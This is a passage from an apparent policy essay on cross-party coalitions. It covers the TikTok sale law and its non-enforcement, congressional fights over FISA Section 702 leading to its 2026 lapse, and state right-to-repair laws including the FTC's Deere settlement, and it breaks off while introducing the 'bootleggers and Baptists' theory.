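In an order on September 25, 2025, Trump declared that a planned joint venture met the law's definition of a sale. The order also ended a committee that Biden had set up to review foreign-controlled apps, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024).

The deal closed in January 2026. Oracle, Silver Lake (an investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment company) each own 15 percent of the venture (Caixin Global, 2026). ByteDance's existing shareholders own 30.1 percent and ByteDance itself 19.9 percent. Most of the venture's board members are American, and Oracle stores the data.

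| What the law required | What the deal provides |
|---|---|
| Chinese owners together hold less than 20 percent | ByteDance holds 19.9 percent |
| No cooperation with ByteDance on running the algorithm | ByteDance licenses the algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American data |
| No other operational relationship with ByteDance | TikTok's existing US companies, outside the venture, keep advertising, marketing and online shopping |

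The deal comes close to the 20 percent limit on Chinese ownership. ByteDance shareholders hold 30.1 percent of the venture, and if they include Chinese investors who together hold as little as 0.1 percent of the venture, Chinese ownership reaches the limit.

The algorithm is a bigger problem. China had long insisted that it stay under Chinese control (Fortune, 2026), so a clean sale needed Beijing's consent as well as ByteDance's. Trivium China (2026) cites a memo in which TikTok's chief executive said that ByteDance would keep the rights to the algorithm and license it for a fee. ByteDance thus has a continuing contract over the technology that Congress named, and it still sells the app's advertising. On an ordinary reading of the law, that is an operational relationship. Defenders can argue that handing over a copy is different from helping to run it, and that the venture controls the copy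 once it has retrained it. Gordon (2026) writes in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal* that the arrangement "looks a lot like a plan that ByteDance" had proposed years earlier.

### The law's supporters mostly kept quiet

A few Republicans objected at first. On the day the deadline passed, Senators Tom Cotton and Pete Ricketts said there was no legal basis for extending it, and Cotton warned companies that serving TikTok could ruin them. Johnson said the law would be enforced. But Congress passed nothing to make Trump enforce it. Rubio, who had urged the Senate to pass the bill, became Trump's secretary of state.

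When the joint venture closed, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wanted to know from the new owners whether the Chinese Communist Party could influence the algorithm and whether Americans' data was secure, according to *TikTok deal is done; Trump wants praise while users fear MAGA tweaks*, which adds that other China hawks appeared to trust the arrangement. The law already prohibited cooperation on the algorithm.

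House Republicans had defied Trump in 2024, when he was a candidate and both parties' leaders in the House supported the bill. Challenging him in 2025 meant confronting a president of their own party over his decision not to enforce the law. Democrats did not press hard either. Fifty of them had voted against the bill, and Chuck Schumer had asked Biden to extend the deadline. Members of both parties stopped pursuing the cause, which differs from partisan capture, where one party takes it over.

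Public support for a ban had also fallen, from 50 percent of adults in March 2023 to 34 percent in early 2025, according to Pew Research Center surveys. Among Republicans it fell from 60 to 39 percent, and among Democrats from 43 to 30. Trump's reversal may explain part of the Republican decline, but overall support had already dropped to 38 percent by the fall of 2023, months before he changed sides, and Democrats had little reason to follow him. Opinion did not polarize as support fell, since the gap between the parties narrowed from 17 points to 9.

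In July 2026 the administration's lawyers concluded that federal employees could use TikTok on government devices again, despite a 2022 law against it. Masnick, Bode and Gellis object in *Bytedance stories* that ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent and that Americans are using the same app as before.

### Did the threat work?

The law's sponsors always denied wanting a ban. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the lead Democratic sponsor, told the House that the bill was meant to keep TikTok operating without Chinese control. By that standard, the threat of a ban arguably succeeded. ByteDance had offered only Project Texas before the law, and afterward it gave up four-fifths of the new venture. Trump's short extensions may also have kept some pressure on ByteDance, since he could have let any of them lapse.

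The other reading is that Trump set the law aside and then approved a deal that suited him. The companies had little to fear after receiving their letters, and the negotiations became part of wider trade talks with China. The White House, ByteDance and Beijing agreed on the buyers and the terms of the license, and the members of Congress who had passed the law had no say.

ByteDance's 19.9 percent stake suggests that each reading is right about a different part of the law. The negotiators must have chosen that figure to stay under the 20 percent limit, so the law still shaped the deal while nobody was enforcing it. They treated the ban on an "operational relationship" much more loosely. The ownership limit is easy to check, but the law left the meaning of "operational relationship" to the president. The coalition got most of the change in ownership it had demanded but much less of the operational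 separation.

### Why the law was easy to suspend

Only the attorney general, whom the president can fire, can sue under the TikTok law, so states and private citizens could not step in when the Justice Department did not enforce it. By contrast, California could still enforce its own net neutrality rules after the Federal Communications Commission dropped the federal ones.

The law was also easier to suspend because it targeted companies such as Apple and Oracle, which had no stake in the dispute over China. They wanted to keep TikTok as a customer without being penalized, and a letter from the attorney general let them do that. The letters mattered more to them because the penalties, which had made the law frightening in January 2025, were so large.

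Enforcing the law would have meant taking a popular app away from 170 million people, who would have known who was responsible. The harm from leaving the app available was uncertain and mostly invisible. Biden had one day to enforce the law and also declined to do so.

Challenging the president's decision in court is difficult too. The law sends every such case to a single appeals court and allows only 90 days to file. A challenger would also have to show a concrete injury, which is hard for someone whose complaint is that TikTok is still available.

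Congress could have let state attorneys general or TikTok's competitors sue, and a promise from Bondi would then have protected Apple much less. But this would have given Meta, for example, a way to hurt a rival, and Massie was already calling the bill a gift to Facebook. It might also have lost votes among members who wanted the federal government alone to handle a dispute with China.

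## How surveillance reformers kept a cross-party bloc for more than a decade

The TikTok law has no expiry date, so Congress never had to vote on it again after President Trump stopped enforcing it. Some of the government's broadest surveillance powers expire unless Congress renews them, and each deadline has reunited the kind of alliance that nearly defunded the National Security Agency's (NSA's) phone records program in 2013. The alliance has rarely had a majority for what it wants, but it has lasted as a blocking coalition that can make renewal difficult and demand concessions in return.

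The bloc has outlasted its original leaders. John Conyers, the Michigan Democrat who sponsored the 2013 amendment with Justin Amash, left Congress in 2017, and Amash left in 2021. Republicans such as Thomas Massie and Andy Biggs and Democrats such as Zoe Lofgren and Pramila Jayapal continued the effort in the House. In the Senate, Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, sponsored one of two large reform bills in 2023. The other came from Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law.

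### Phone records and foreigners' messages

The 2013 vote concerned Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The NSA used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. These showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The government argued that all the records were relevant because some might later lead to a terrorist. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in May 2015.

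Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers the messages themselves. Congress added it in 2008 so the government would not need a separate court order for every foreigner it wanted to monitor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court once a year for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. If the court approves the rules, the agencies can order American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' communications for up to a year.

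The targets must be foreigners outside the United States. The government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). But if a woman in Ohio emails a supplier in Turkey who is a target, her message may end up in the database too. An FBI agent can later search the database for her email address and read the message without a warrant, though the agent would need one to get it from her email company.

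Reformers want a judge to approve such searches first. Their opponents reply that the government has already collected the messages lawfully. CSIS's *Section 702*, from a Washington think tank, compares the FBI's search to getting a suspect's tax returns from the tax agency. It also notes that the surveillance court has ruled four times that such a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. The tax comparison is imperfect, because taxpayers send their returns to the government and the woman in Ohio did not send the government her email. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a federal district court became the first to hold that these searches require a warrant in February 2025, and the case is on appeal.

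The government also says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. That is a strong argument for collecting foreigners' messages, but it has little bearing on a warrant rule, which would apply only to searches for Americans and leave the collection unchanged.

### Why a deadline helps a minority

Leaders can block an ordinary bill by not scheduling a vote on it, as happened to the main antitrust bills. But a surveillance program whose legal authority is expiring ends unless Congress renews it, so leaders who want to keep it have to bring a bill to the floor. Reformers then need only 41 senators to hold up the bill. In the House, a few dissenters in the majority party may be enough, because the minority usually votes against the rules for debate.

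The reformers' first big success came when Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015. Senate Republican leaders wanted to extend it unchanged, but Rand Paul used Senate procedures to delay an extension until the law lapsed. The next day the Senate approved the USA FREEDOM Act, which the House had already passed. The act ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies, from which the NSA could request those connected to a particular suspect.

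In early 2019 the NSA stopped using this narrower program, which had been costly and error-prone. Section 215 expired again in March 2020. Congress came close to renewing it that spring, but the House dropped the bill after Trump, angry about the FBI's surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto. Congress has not restored the power. The coalition therefore passes both the enactment and survival tests on phone records.

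Supporters of surveillance can use the same deadlines. The Congressional Research Service notes that changes to Section 702 have generally come with renewals, and some changes in the 2024 renewal expanded it. Congress allowed its use against foreign drug trafficking and extended the duty to cooperate to companies with access to communications equipment. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits, told Congress that the extension covers a "dizzying range" of businesses (Goitein (2026)).

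### Votes under three presidents

The table shows the share of each party that voted with the reformers, meaning for a restriction or against a renewal.

| Vote | President | Result | Democrats for reform | Republicans for reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, July 2013: defund bulk phone records | Obama | Failed, 205–217 | 57% | 41% |
| House, June 2014: defund warrantless searches for Americans | Obama | Passed, 293–123 | 84% | 59% |
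| House, May 2015: USA FREEDOM Act | Obama | Passed, 338–88 | 78% | 81% |
| House, January 2018: renew Section 702 | Trump | Passed, 256–164 | 65% | 19% |
| Senate, May 2020: require a warrant for web browsing records | Trump | Failed, 59–37 (needed 60) | 78%* | 47% |
| House, April 2024: require a warrant for Section 702 searches | Biden | Failed, 212–212 | 40% | 60% |
| House, April 2024: renew Section 702 | Biden | Passed, 273–147 | 29% | 41% |
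| House, June 2026: extend Section 702 briefly | Trump | Failed, 198–218 | 97% | 9% |

*Includes independents who sat with the Democrats.

The three votes on renewing or extending Section 702 are the clearest test of whether members change sides when their party holds the White House. Opposition among Democrats fell from 65 percent under Trump to 29 percent under Biden, then rose to 97 percent in Trump's second term. Among Republicans, it rose from 19 to 41 percent, then fell to 9 percent. Members of both parties were more willing to deny the power to the other party's president, as research on party cues suggests they would be.

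These percentages can't show how many members switched, because many left Congress between votes. The bills also differed. The June 2026 bill was only a short extension, which a Republican reformer could accept to keep negotiating, and Democrats had a separate reason to oppose it.

The votes under Obama fit the pattern less well. In 2014 a higher share of Democrats than Republicans voted to restrict warrantless searches, though a Democrat was president. Edward Snowden's disclosures were only a year old. The vote was also fairly safe, since it was on an amendment to a spending bill, and Congress dropped the restriction from the final version. The 2015 vote on the USA FREEDOM Act is hard to classify because reformers disagreed about the bill. Conyers voted for it, while Amash voted against it because he thought it was too weak.

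In 2018, 45 Republicans opposed renewal even though their own party's president wanted it, and in 2024, 59 Democrats did the same. Together they would make up about a quarter of the House, far too few to pass a warrant rule. The rest of the reformers' votes have come mostly from whichever party is out of power, and the two parties rarely supply extra votes at the same time.

One more vote would have changed the result on two occasions. The 2020 amendment fell one vote short of 60 while four senators were absent, including Bernie Sanders, a longtime critic of mass surveillance. In 2024 Speaker Mike Johnson voted against the warrant rule, which failed on a tie. Johnson had sympathized with the reformers as a member of the Judiciary Committee, but said classified briefings he received as speaker had given him a different perspective.

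### Fewer searches, but no warrant rule

The FBI now searches for Americans far less often. It estimated that it made just under 3.4 million such searches between December 2020 and November 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. More than half came from one investigation of Russian hackers, in which agents checked large batches of possible victims. The count was 119,383 in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The FBI changed its counting method, so the first figure isn't fully comparable with the later ones, but the count fell 94 percent between 2022 and 2025 alone. Goitein warns that the FBI has failed to track all its searches and that the true number may be much higher.

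Much of the decline came before Congress acted. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its systems so that agents no longer searched Section 702 data by default, and it began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The surveillance court had been criticizing the FBI's conduct. One of the court's opinions, cited in *FISA Fact Sheet 702* by the conservative group Citizens for Renewing America, described more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. Some were for people suspected of taking part in the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, and others were for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020, which gave both wings of the coalition a reason to object. Section 702's approaching expiration may have added to the pressure, because the FBI had to persuade Congress that it had reformed.

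In 2024 Congress wrote many of the FBI's internal rules into law. An agent now generally needs approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching collected data for an American, and from the FBI's deputy director before searching for a politician or journalist. With few exceptions, agents may not search for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime. The law also permanently banned collecting messages that mention a target but are not to or from one.

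The 2024 law was therefore a substitute for a warrant rule, though it had real effects. Its defenders can say that approval inside the FBI has worked. Reformers can reply that the officials who approve searches, unlike judges, answer to the president. The drop in searches also weakens the argument that warrants would overwhelm the FBI, since 7,413 a year is about 20 a day.

### How the 2026 deal collapsed

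Trump has taken several positions on Section 702. On the morning of the House vote in January 2018, he criticized the program on Twitter and then endorsed it within two hours. When he signed the renewal eight days later, he said the program had "unquestionably saved American lives," as quoted by the House Intelligence Committee (2023). In April 2024, as a candidate, he told Republicans to "KILL FISA" because of the surveillance of his former adviser, which investigators had carried out under a different part of the act. Nineteen House Republicans then blocked debate on a five-year renewal. Johnson got a bill through only after shortening the renewal to two years, which set the next deadline for April 2026.

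By then Trump was president again and wanted the law extended, but some groups on the right still disagreed. Citizens for Renewing America asked Congress in its *FACT SHEET* to require warrants or let the law expire, even though the group's founder, Russell Vought, was Trump's budget director. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group more often allied with the left, took much the same position that June.

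Congress couldn't agree on privacy protections and passed short extensions of FISA Section 702 instead. The first moved the deadline to April 30 (Mondaq, *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*), and a later one moved it to June 12. Negotiators then seemed to be nearing a three-year renewal with moderate reforms but no warrant rule (McDaniel 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed a three-year extension, and Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, appeared to support it.

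On June 2, Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal agency that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, had no intelligence experience, and had referred several of Trump's perceived enemies to the Justice Department for alleged mortgage fraud. Warner asked whether it made sense to give such a person "the keys to the 18 intelligence agencies." Democrats who had supported Section 702 for years then said they would let it lapse. Trump said on June 4 that Pulte would not be the permanent director, but an acting director can serve for at least 210 days without Senate approval.

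Early the next morning, the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a long-term renewal. Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026) lists seven Republicans who joined the Democrats in voting against it, including Lee, Paul and Josh Hawley. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania was the only Democrat who voted for it.

The House rejected a short extension on June 11 by 218 to 198, with 19 Republicans against it and 7 Democrats in favor. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, said negotiations could resume only if Trump reversed the choice of Pulte. Hours later, Trump named Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as his nominee for the permanent job, but said Pulte would still serve "for a short while." Members of both chambers left town, and Section 702 expired the next day.

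### Why the surveillance continued

The surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that under a transition rule in the 2008 law, any order or directive already in force continues until its own expiration date. Lawmakers say the surveillance court approved the program in March 2026 for another year. The approval is still classified, but the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until March 17, 2027.

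Some members of Congress had doubted that companies would keep cooperating. Jim Himes of Connecticut, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said before the lapse that no court had ever tested the theory. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, worried that companies would lose their protection from customer lawsuits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the transition rule preserves both that protection and the companies' duty to comply. In 2008, the surveillance court ruled that it could still enforce orders issued under the temporary law that preceded Section 702, even though that law had expired. A company that refuses now could be fined $250,000 a day.

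The real deadline is therefore in March. After that, without a new law, the government would generally have to apply to the court separately for each target and show probable cause that the target was a foreign power, such as a foreign government, or an agent of one. Covering as many targets as in 2025 would take more than 950 applications a day, and many current targets would not qualify.

The administration may also try to act without Congress. On June 6, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. President George W. Bush ran a surveillance program on claimed presidential authority until it became public in 2005. Letting a surveillance law expire may therefore not end the surveillance if a president claims the authority to continue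 it.

### Reformers or the Pulte quarrel?

*A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (DiMolfetta, 2026) attributes the lapse to a long standoff over both privacy and the leadership of the intelligence agencies. The votes show that both disputes mattered. If the 19 House Republicans who voted no had supported the extension, it would have had a majority of 217 to 199, as Dragu (2026) points out in *FISA 702 Defeated*, an article in a right-wing magazine. Support from 11 more Democrats would also have produced a majority, and those votes would probably have been easy to find without the quarrel over Pulte, since 147 Democrats had voted to renew the law in 2024.

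The quarrel mattered even more in the Senate, where Democrats had enough votes to block a bill on their own. Before Trump chose Pulte, the most likely outcome was a three-year renewal without a warrant requirement, which would have been a defeat for the reformers.

The lapse was mostly a by-product of the Pulte quarrel, but the quarrel could end the law only because the reformers had kept it on short extensions. Republican holdouts had forced the shorter renewal in 2024, and the dispute over warrants had prevented a long-term deal in the spring of 2026. Something similar happened to Section 215 in 2020, when Trump's anger at the FBI helped defeat a bill that reformers had already delayed.

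By the enactment test for blocking coalitions, the reformers stopped a renewal but not the surveillance itself. They also have a better chance of winning a warrant rule, because Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and the president's opponents will control Congress at the March deadline. The USA FREEDOM Act also passed under a divided government in 2015, with a Republican Congress and a Democratic president, although Republican leaders in the Senate had resisted it. Wyden said in November that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

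### The effort to renew the law before January

Himes and Warner, who both refused in June to renew the law, now want Congress to renew it before the new members arrive. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, told The Hill that waiting until early 2027 would produce "a very different 702." *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year since 1961, and it used the December 2023 bill to extend Section 702 for four months.

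Attaching the renewal of Section 702 to the defense bill would take away much of the reformers' leverage. They would have to vote against the whole bill to stop the renewal, and might get no separate vote on warrants. House leaders had used a similar method for the TikTok law. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* (2026) reports that more than 25 advocacy groups asked Congress on November 12 to keep Section 702 out of the defense bill and other must-pass legislation. The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress that month asking it to restore Section 702.

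The House Armed Services Committee released a final 4,110-page defense bill on December 8. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the House and Senate still appeared to differ on how to proceed, because the Senate wanted to combine the bill with many others, including one to keep the government funded. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists nine divisions, none of them devoted to FISA, although a renewal could fit under the headings for intelligence or "other matters." If Congress adjourns without renewing Section 702, the new Congress will have about ten weeks before the court's approval runs out.

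## How right to repair advanced state by state

Campaigners for a right to repair could move on to another state whenever they lost, whereas surveillance reformers have to wait years for each deadline in Congress. By March 2025, legislators had introduced repair bills in all 50 states, according to Techdirt's *All 50 States Have Now Pushed ‘Right To Repair’ Laws* (2025). At least ten states have now passed one, but Congress has not.

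Right-to-repair campaigners want manufacturers to offer owners and independent repair shops, at a fair price, the same parts, tools, manuals and software that authorized dealers get. They also oppose parts pairing, in which software ties a component to one device, so a replacement works badly or not at all until the manufacturer's software accepts it. For example, several generations of iPhone stopped adjusting their screen colors to the surrounding light if a shop replaced the screen with a genuine one from another iPhone.

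### A tractor that stops at harvest

Suppose a farmer's tractor is hauling grain away from a combine when a sensor in its exhaust system fails. The tractor's computer records a fault and cuts the engine's power, which farmers call limp mode. The farmer can buy a new sensor and fit it in an hour, but the computer may not accept the part or restore full power until someone pairs the sensor and clears the fault with software that only dealers have. If the dealer's technician can't come for two days and the farm harvests 100 acres a day, 200 acres of grain stay in the field, exposed to the weather.

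St. James writes in *Deere Settlement Gives Farmers Repair Claim Deadline Window* that farmers who sued Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors, argued that delays during planting, spraying and harvest can be costly, especially in remote areas.

### From cars in Massachusetts to electronics in Kansas

Massachusetts voters approved the first right-to-repair law for cars in 2012. Carmakers did not want to face a different law in every state, so in January 2014 they agreed to follow the Massachusetts law's main terms nationwide. Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food later put similar pressure on food companies. By 2020 newer cars were sending repair data wirelessly to their manufacturers, so Massachusetts voters extended their law to cover that data.

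| Law | Main subject | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2012 | Cars | About 86 percent of voters |
| Massachusetts, 2020 | Wireless data from cars | 75 percent of voters |
| New York, 2022 | Consumer electronics | Senate 59–4, Assembly 145–1 |
| California, 2023 | Electronics and appliances | Senate 38–0, Assembly 65–0 |
| Oregon, 2024 | Consumer electronics | Senate 25–5, House 42–13 |
| Washington, 2025 | Consumer electronics | Senate 48–1, House 94–1 |
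| Texas, 2025 | Consumer electronics | Senate 31–0, House 126–0 |
| Kansas, 2026 | Consumer electronics | Senate 40–0, House 122–2 |

New York's legislature passed its right-to-repair bill almost unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed it in December 2022 only after legislators agreed to changes that manufacturers wanted. The final law excluded older devices and equipment sold only to businesses or governments. The changes also let manufacturers supply a whole assembly instead of a single component if fitting the component might cause injury, and removed a requirement that they help repair shops get past security locks. Techdirt's *NY’s ‘Right To Repair’ Law Was Neutered By Lobbyists And Governor Hochul* (2024) describes an effort by some legislators to undo the changes.

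Colorado passed right-to-repair laws for wheelchairs in 2022, farm equipment in 2023 and most other electronics in 2024. In January 2023, Deere tried to make the farm law unnecessary by promising the American Farm Bureau Federation, the country's largest farm lobby, that farmers would get better access to repair tools. In return, the federation agreed to encourage its state branches not to support repair laws. Colorado passed the farm law that April anyway.

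Minnesota passed a right to repair law for electronics in May 2023 as part of a larger bill. California followed in October, after Apple dropped its long opposition and endorsed the bill. But Apple opposed Oregon's bill the next year because it was the first to restrict parts pairing.

Texas mattered because every earlier electronics repair law had come from a state with a Democratic governor. iFixit, which sells repair parts and campaigns for these laws, reports in *Texas Is Fixin’ to Fix Repair* that the votes in Texas were unanimous. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, the conservative think tank behind the Right on Crime campaign for prison reform, praised the law, according to Manufacturing Dive.

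Connecticut's repair law took effect in July 2026. In Kansas, a consulting firm requested the repair bill on behalf of Garmin, a navigation device maker with its main US offices in the state, according to the Kansas Legislature's *HB 2700* (2026). A manufacturer may ask for such a law because it prefers a mild one now to a strict one later. Farm equipment dealers testified against the bill, and the final version exempts farm equipment. It applies only to devices made for sale from July 2027, according to KLRD's *Legislative Highlights 2026* (2026), a summary by the legislature's research staff.

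### What a strong law has that a weak one lacks

Colorado's laws of 2023 and 2024 are among the strongest, and Texas's is among the weakest.

| | Colorado | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Farm equipment | Covered | Exempt |
| Business equipment | Mostly covered | Covers only products sold to consumers |
| Parts pairing | Manufacturers may not use it to block or degrade a replacement part | Manufacturers may require remote authorization before a part works |
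| When access begins | January 2024 for farm equipment, January 2026 for most electronics | Up to a year after a product's first sale in Texas |
| Who can sue | The attorney general, and a repair company has also filed suits | Only the attorney general |

A Texan with a broken phone may therefore get the right part and still need the manufacturer's permission to use it. Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026) warns repair shops to check what they can order before promising a repair.

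Weak terms may explain some of the unanimous votes. Oregon's law, which restricts pairing, drew 18 no votes, while the weaker Texas law drew none. But Washington's law also restricts pairing and drew only two, so legislators don't always have to weaken a bill to get support from both parties.

A more serious weakness is that no state had enforced its existing repair laws as of 2026, though legislators in 22 states introduced more than 50 repair bills that year, according to Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026). The laws clearly pass the enactment test but only half of the survival test, because they remain in force without officials applying them.

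Private lawsuits may partly make up for a lack of state enforcement. Bode (2026) reports that Acme Revival, which connects owners of broken electronics with repair technicians, sued three companies under Colorado's law in 2026. One of them, Toast, makes payment terminals for restaurants. If Acme wins, other manufacturers will have a reason to obey the law even if the attorney general never acts.

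### Safety, security and copyright

Manufacturers say that an untrained person may puncture a phone's lithium battery, which can catch fire. The FTC asked them for evidence, and in 2021 all four commissioners, two from each party, approved a report to Congress that found little evidence to support manufacturers' restrictions on repair. Manufacturers had not shown that independent shops were more careless than authorized ones. The battery risk is real, but a shop with the official manual and tools is less likely to have an accident than one without them.

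Some also worry that farmers will use repair software to disable pollution controls or increase an engine's power. The settlement of the farmers' lawsuit against Deere separates repair from modification, at least on paper, by giving farmers repair tools but limiting changes to core software and factory performance settings.

The security objection is stronger for cars, but it was a good reason only to change how mechanics got the data, not to withhold it. In June 2023 the federal road safety agency told carmakers not to comply with the 2020 Massachusetts law, because hackers might use the remote access it required to control steering or brakes. Two months later the agency accepted a safer way to comply, through a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, which a hacker could use only near the car.

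A 1998 federal copyright law generally forbids breaking a digital lock on software, even to fix one's own machine. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and has done so for cars, tractors and consumer devices. The US Copyright Office plans to recommend renewing the exemption for consumer devices, according to the Tech Care Association. But these exemptions don't allow anyone to sell a tool for breaking the lock, and few owners can make their own. State repair laws largely avoid this problem by requiring the manufacturer to supply the tool, without requiring it to give up its copyright.

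### Why Congress has done less

Right-to-repair bills for cars, farm equipment and electronics have all stalled in Congress. The REPAIR Act, which would give owners and independent garages access to car data, has sponsors from both parties, but carmakers and dealers still disagree with the makers of replacement parts about who should get the data, as CBT News' *Trump signs memo backing Americans’ right to repair their own cars* reports.

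Military repair came closest to passing. In July 2025 Elizabeth Warren and Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, proposed requiring contractors to give the armed forces the materials needed to fix their own equipment. The White House supported the idea, and the House and Senate each passed a version in their annual defense bills. Defense contractors lobbied against it, and the negotiators who wrote the final bill that December left it out. Members could then only accept or reject the whole bill, so most never had to vote against military repair.

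### The case against Deere

The FTC has done more for farmers than Congress has. It sued Deere on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, alleging that Deere had monopolized repairs by giving its full repair software only to dealers. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican whom President Trump soon made chairman, voted against suing but then kept the case going. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), he explains that he had objected to interrupting settlement talks, not to the suit's goal.

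The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states settled with Deere on July 8, 2026. FTC officials say Deere must give farmers and independent shops the same repair software functions as its dealers, including the ability to clear fault codes, pair new parts and restart a machine after an emissions shutdown. A farmer whose machine has a failed sensor could then finish the job without waiting for a technician. Deere has until December 31, 2026 to release the functions it still withholds.

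The settlement also tries to close some obvious loopholes:

- Deere must consider what farmers can afford when it sets prices.
- It must release future repair tools once more than half of its US dealer locations have them.
- It must instruct dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) contains one exception. An unnamed company supplies engines for a few Deere models and must approve some of the functions before Deere can share them.

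The order will have the force of law once Judge Iain Johnston signs it, but Deere agreed to comply in the meantime. The case was still pending in late July, according to the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission v. Deere & Company*. Deere did not admit breaking the law. It will pay the states $1 million for their costs, and has separately agreed to pay farmers $99 million to end their class action. The court is expected to approve that payment in early 2027, according to Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026).

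Ferguson argues that settling helps farmers sooner than a trial would have. But the order binds only one company, for ten years, and no court has ruled that withholding repair software is illegal, so other manufacturers face no precedent. Daily Yonder's *Congress needs to codify farmers’ Right-to-Repair* (2026) calls the settlement a good start but not enough. MATR's *Congress Must Secure Farmers’ Right to Repair John Deere Equipment* (2026) reports that Warren has introduced the FARM Act, which would put farmers' right to repair into law.

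### Why both parties have stayed

Right to repair probably benefited from making a concrete demand. A progressive who distrusts monopolies and a conservative who believes in property rights can both support a farmer's right to buy a sensor and the software to install it. They don't have to agree on whether large companies need more regulation in general, which divided opponents of the bank bailouts. But concreteness can't be the whole explanation, because GMO labeling was just as concrete and voters in four states rejected it.

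Low national attention could explain repair's progress in state legislatures, where a vote for repair gave no president a victory. It doesn't explain the result in Massachusetts in 2020, where carmakers and parts retailers spent roughly $50 million on opposing sides of a ballot campaign. Opponents' advertisements warned that criminals could use vehicle data to stalk drivers, but three-quarters of voters still said yes. Publicity seems to do little harm when neither political party has taken a side.

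Members of both parties can also see constituents who would benefit, since nearly every district has people with broken phones and many have independent repair shops that would gain customers. This doesn't fully explain the farm laws. Farmers are an important Republican constituency, yet Texas and Kansas exempted farm equipment, while Colorado's Democratic legislature covered it. Some Colorado Republicans were torn between farmers who wanted the bill and equipment businesses that opposed it. An organized ally can matter more than a larger number of voters who would benefit, as Karol's research on parties would suggest.

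Presidents of both parties have now backed right to repair. Biden told the Federal Trade Commission in 2021 to consider limiting repair restrictions. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on car repair, published by the White House as *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, which followed a similar policy for farm equipment in February. The memorandum directs the Environmental Protection Agency to clarify which emissions repairs owners may do and to make it easier to certify replacement parts. Opponents of regulation can support it more easily because it relaxes government rules without requiring manufacturers to share anything.

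Conservatives have begun to give Trump the credit. Miller (2026) says in *Trump, John Deere, and Farmers' Right to Repair* that companies had squeezed farmers for too long and "Trump just did something about it." Frances Lee's research suggests that this should make Democrats less willing to help. So far it hasn't. The attorneys general of all five states that joined the Deere settlement are Democrats, and Warren wants to go further than Trump has. Support from presidents of both parties may matter more than support from any one president. Most state legislatures will next meet in early 2027, in their first regular sessions since Trump signed the memorandum.

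## What commercial allies add to a coalition and what they cost it

Parts retailers helped pay for the 2020 right-to-repair campaign in Massachusetts, and they stood to sell more parts if it won. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between firms and moral campaigners "bootleggers and Baptists." Opponents of AI regulation now use the phrase to accuse the leading AI companies of spreading fear for profit.

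### Yandle's theory

In 1976 Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that many of them already knew plenty, and that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules.

The name comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. The general theory has five parts:

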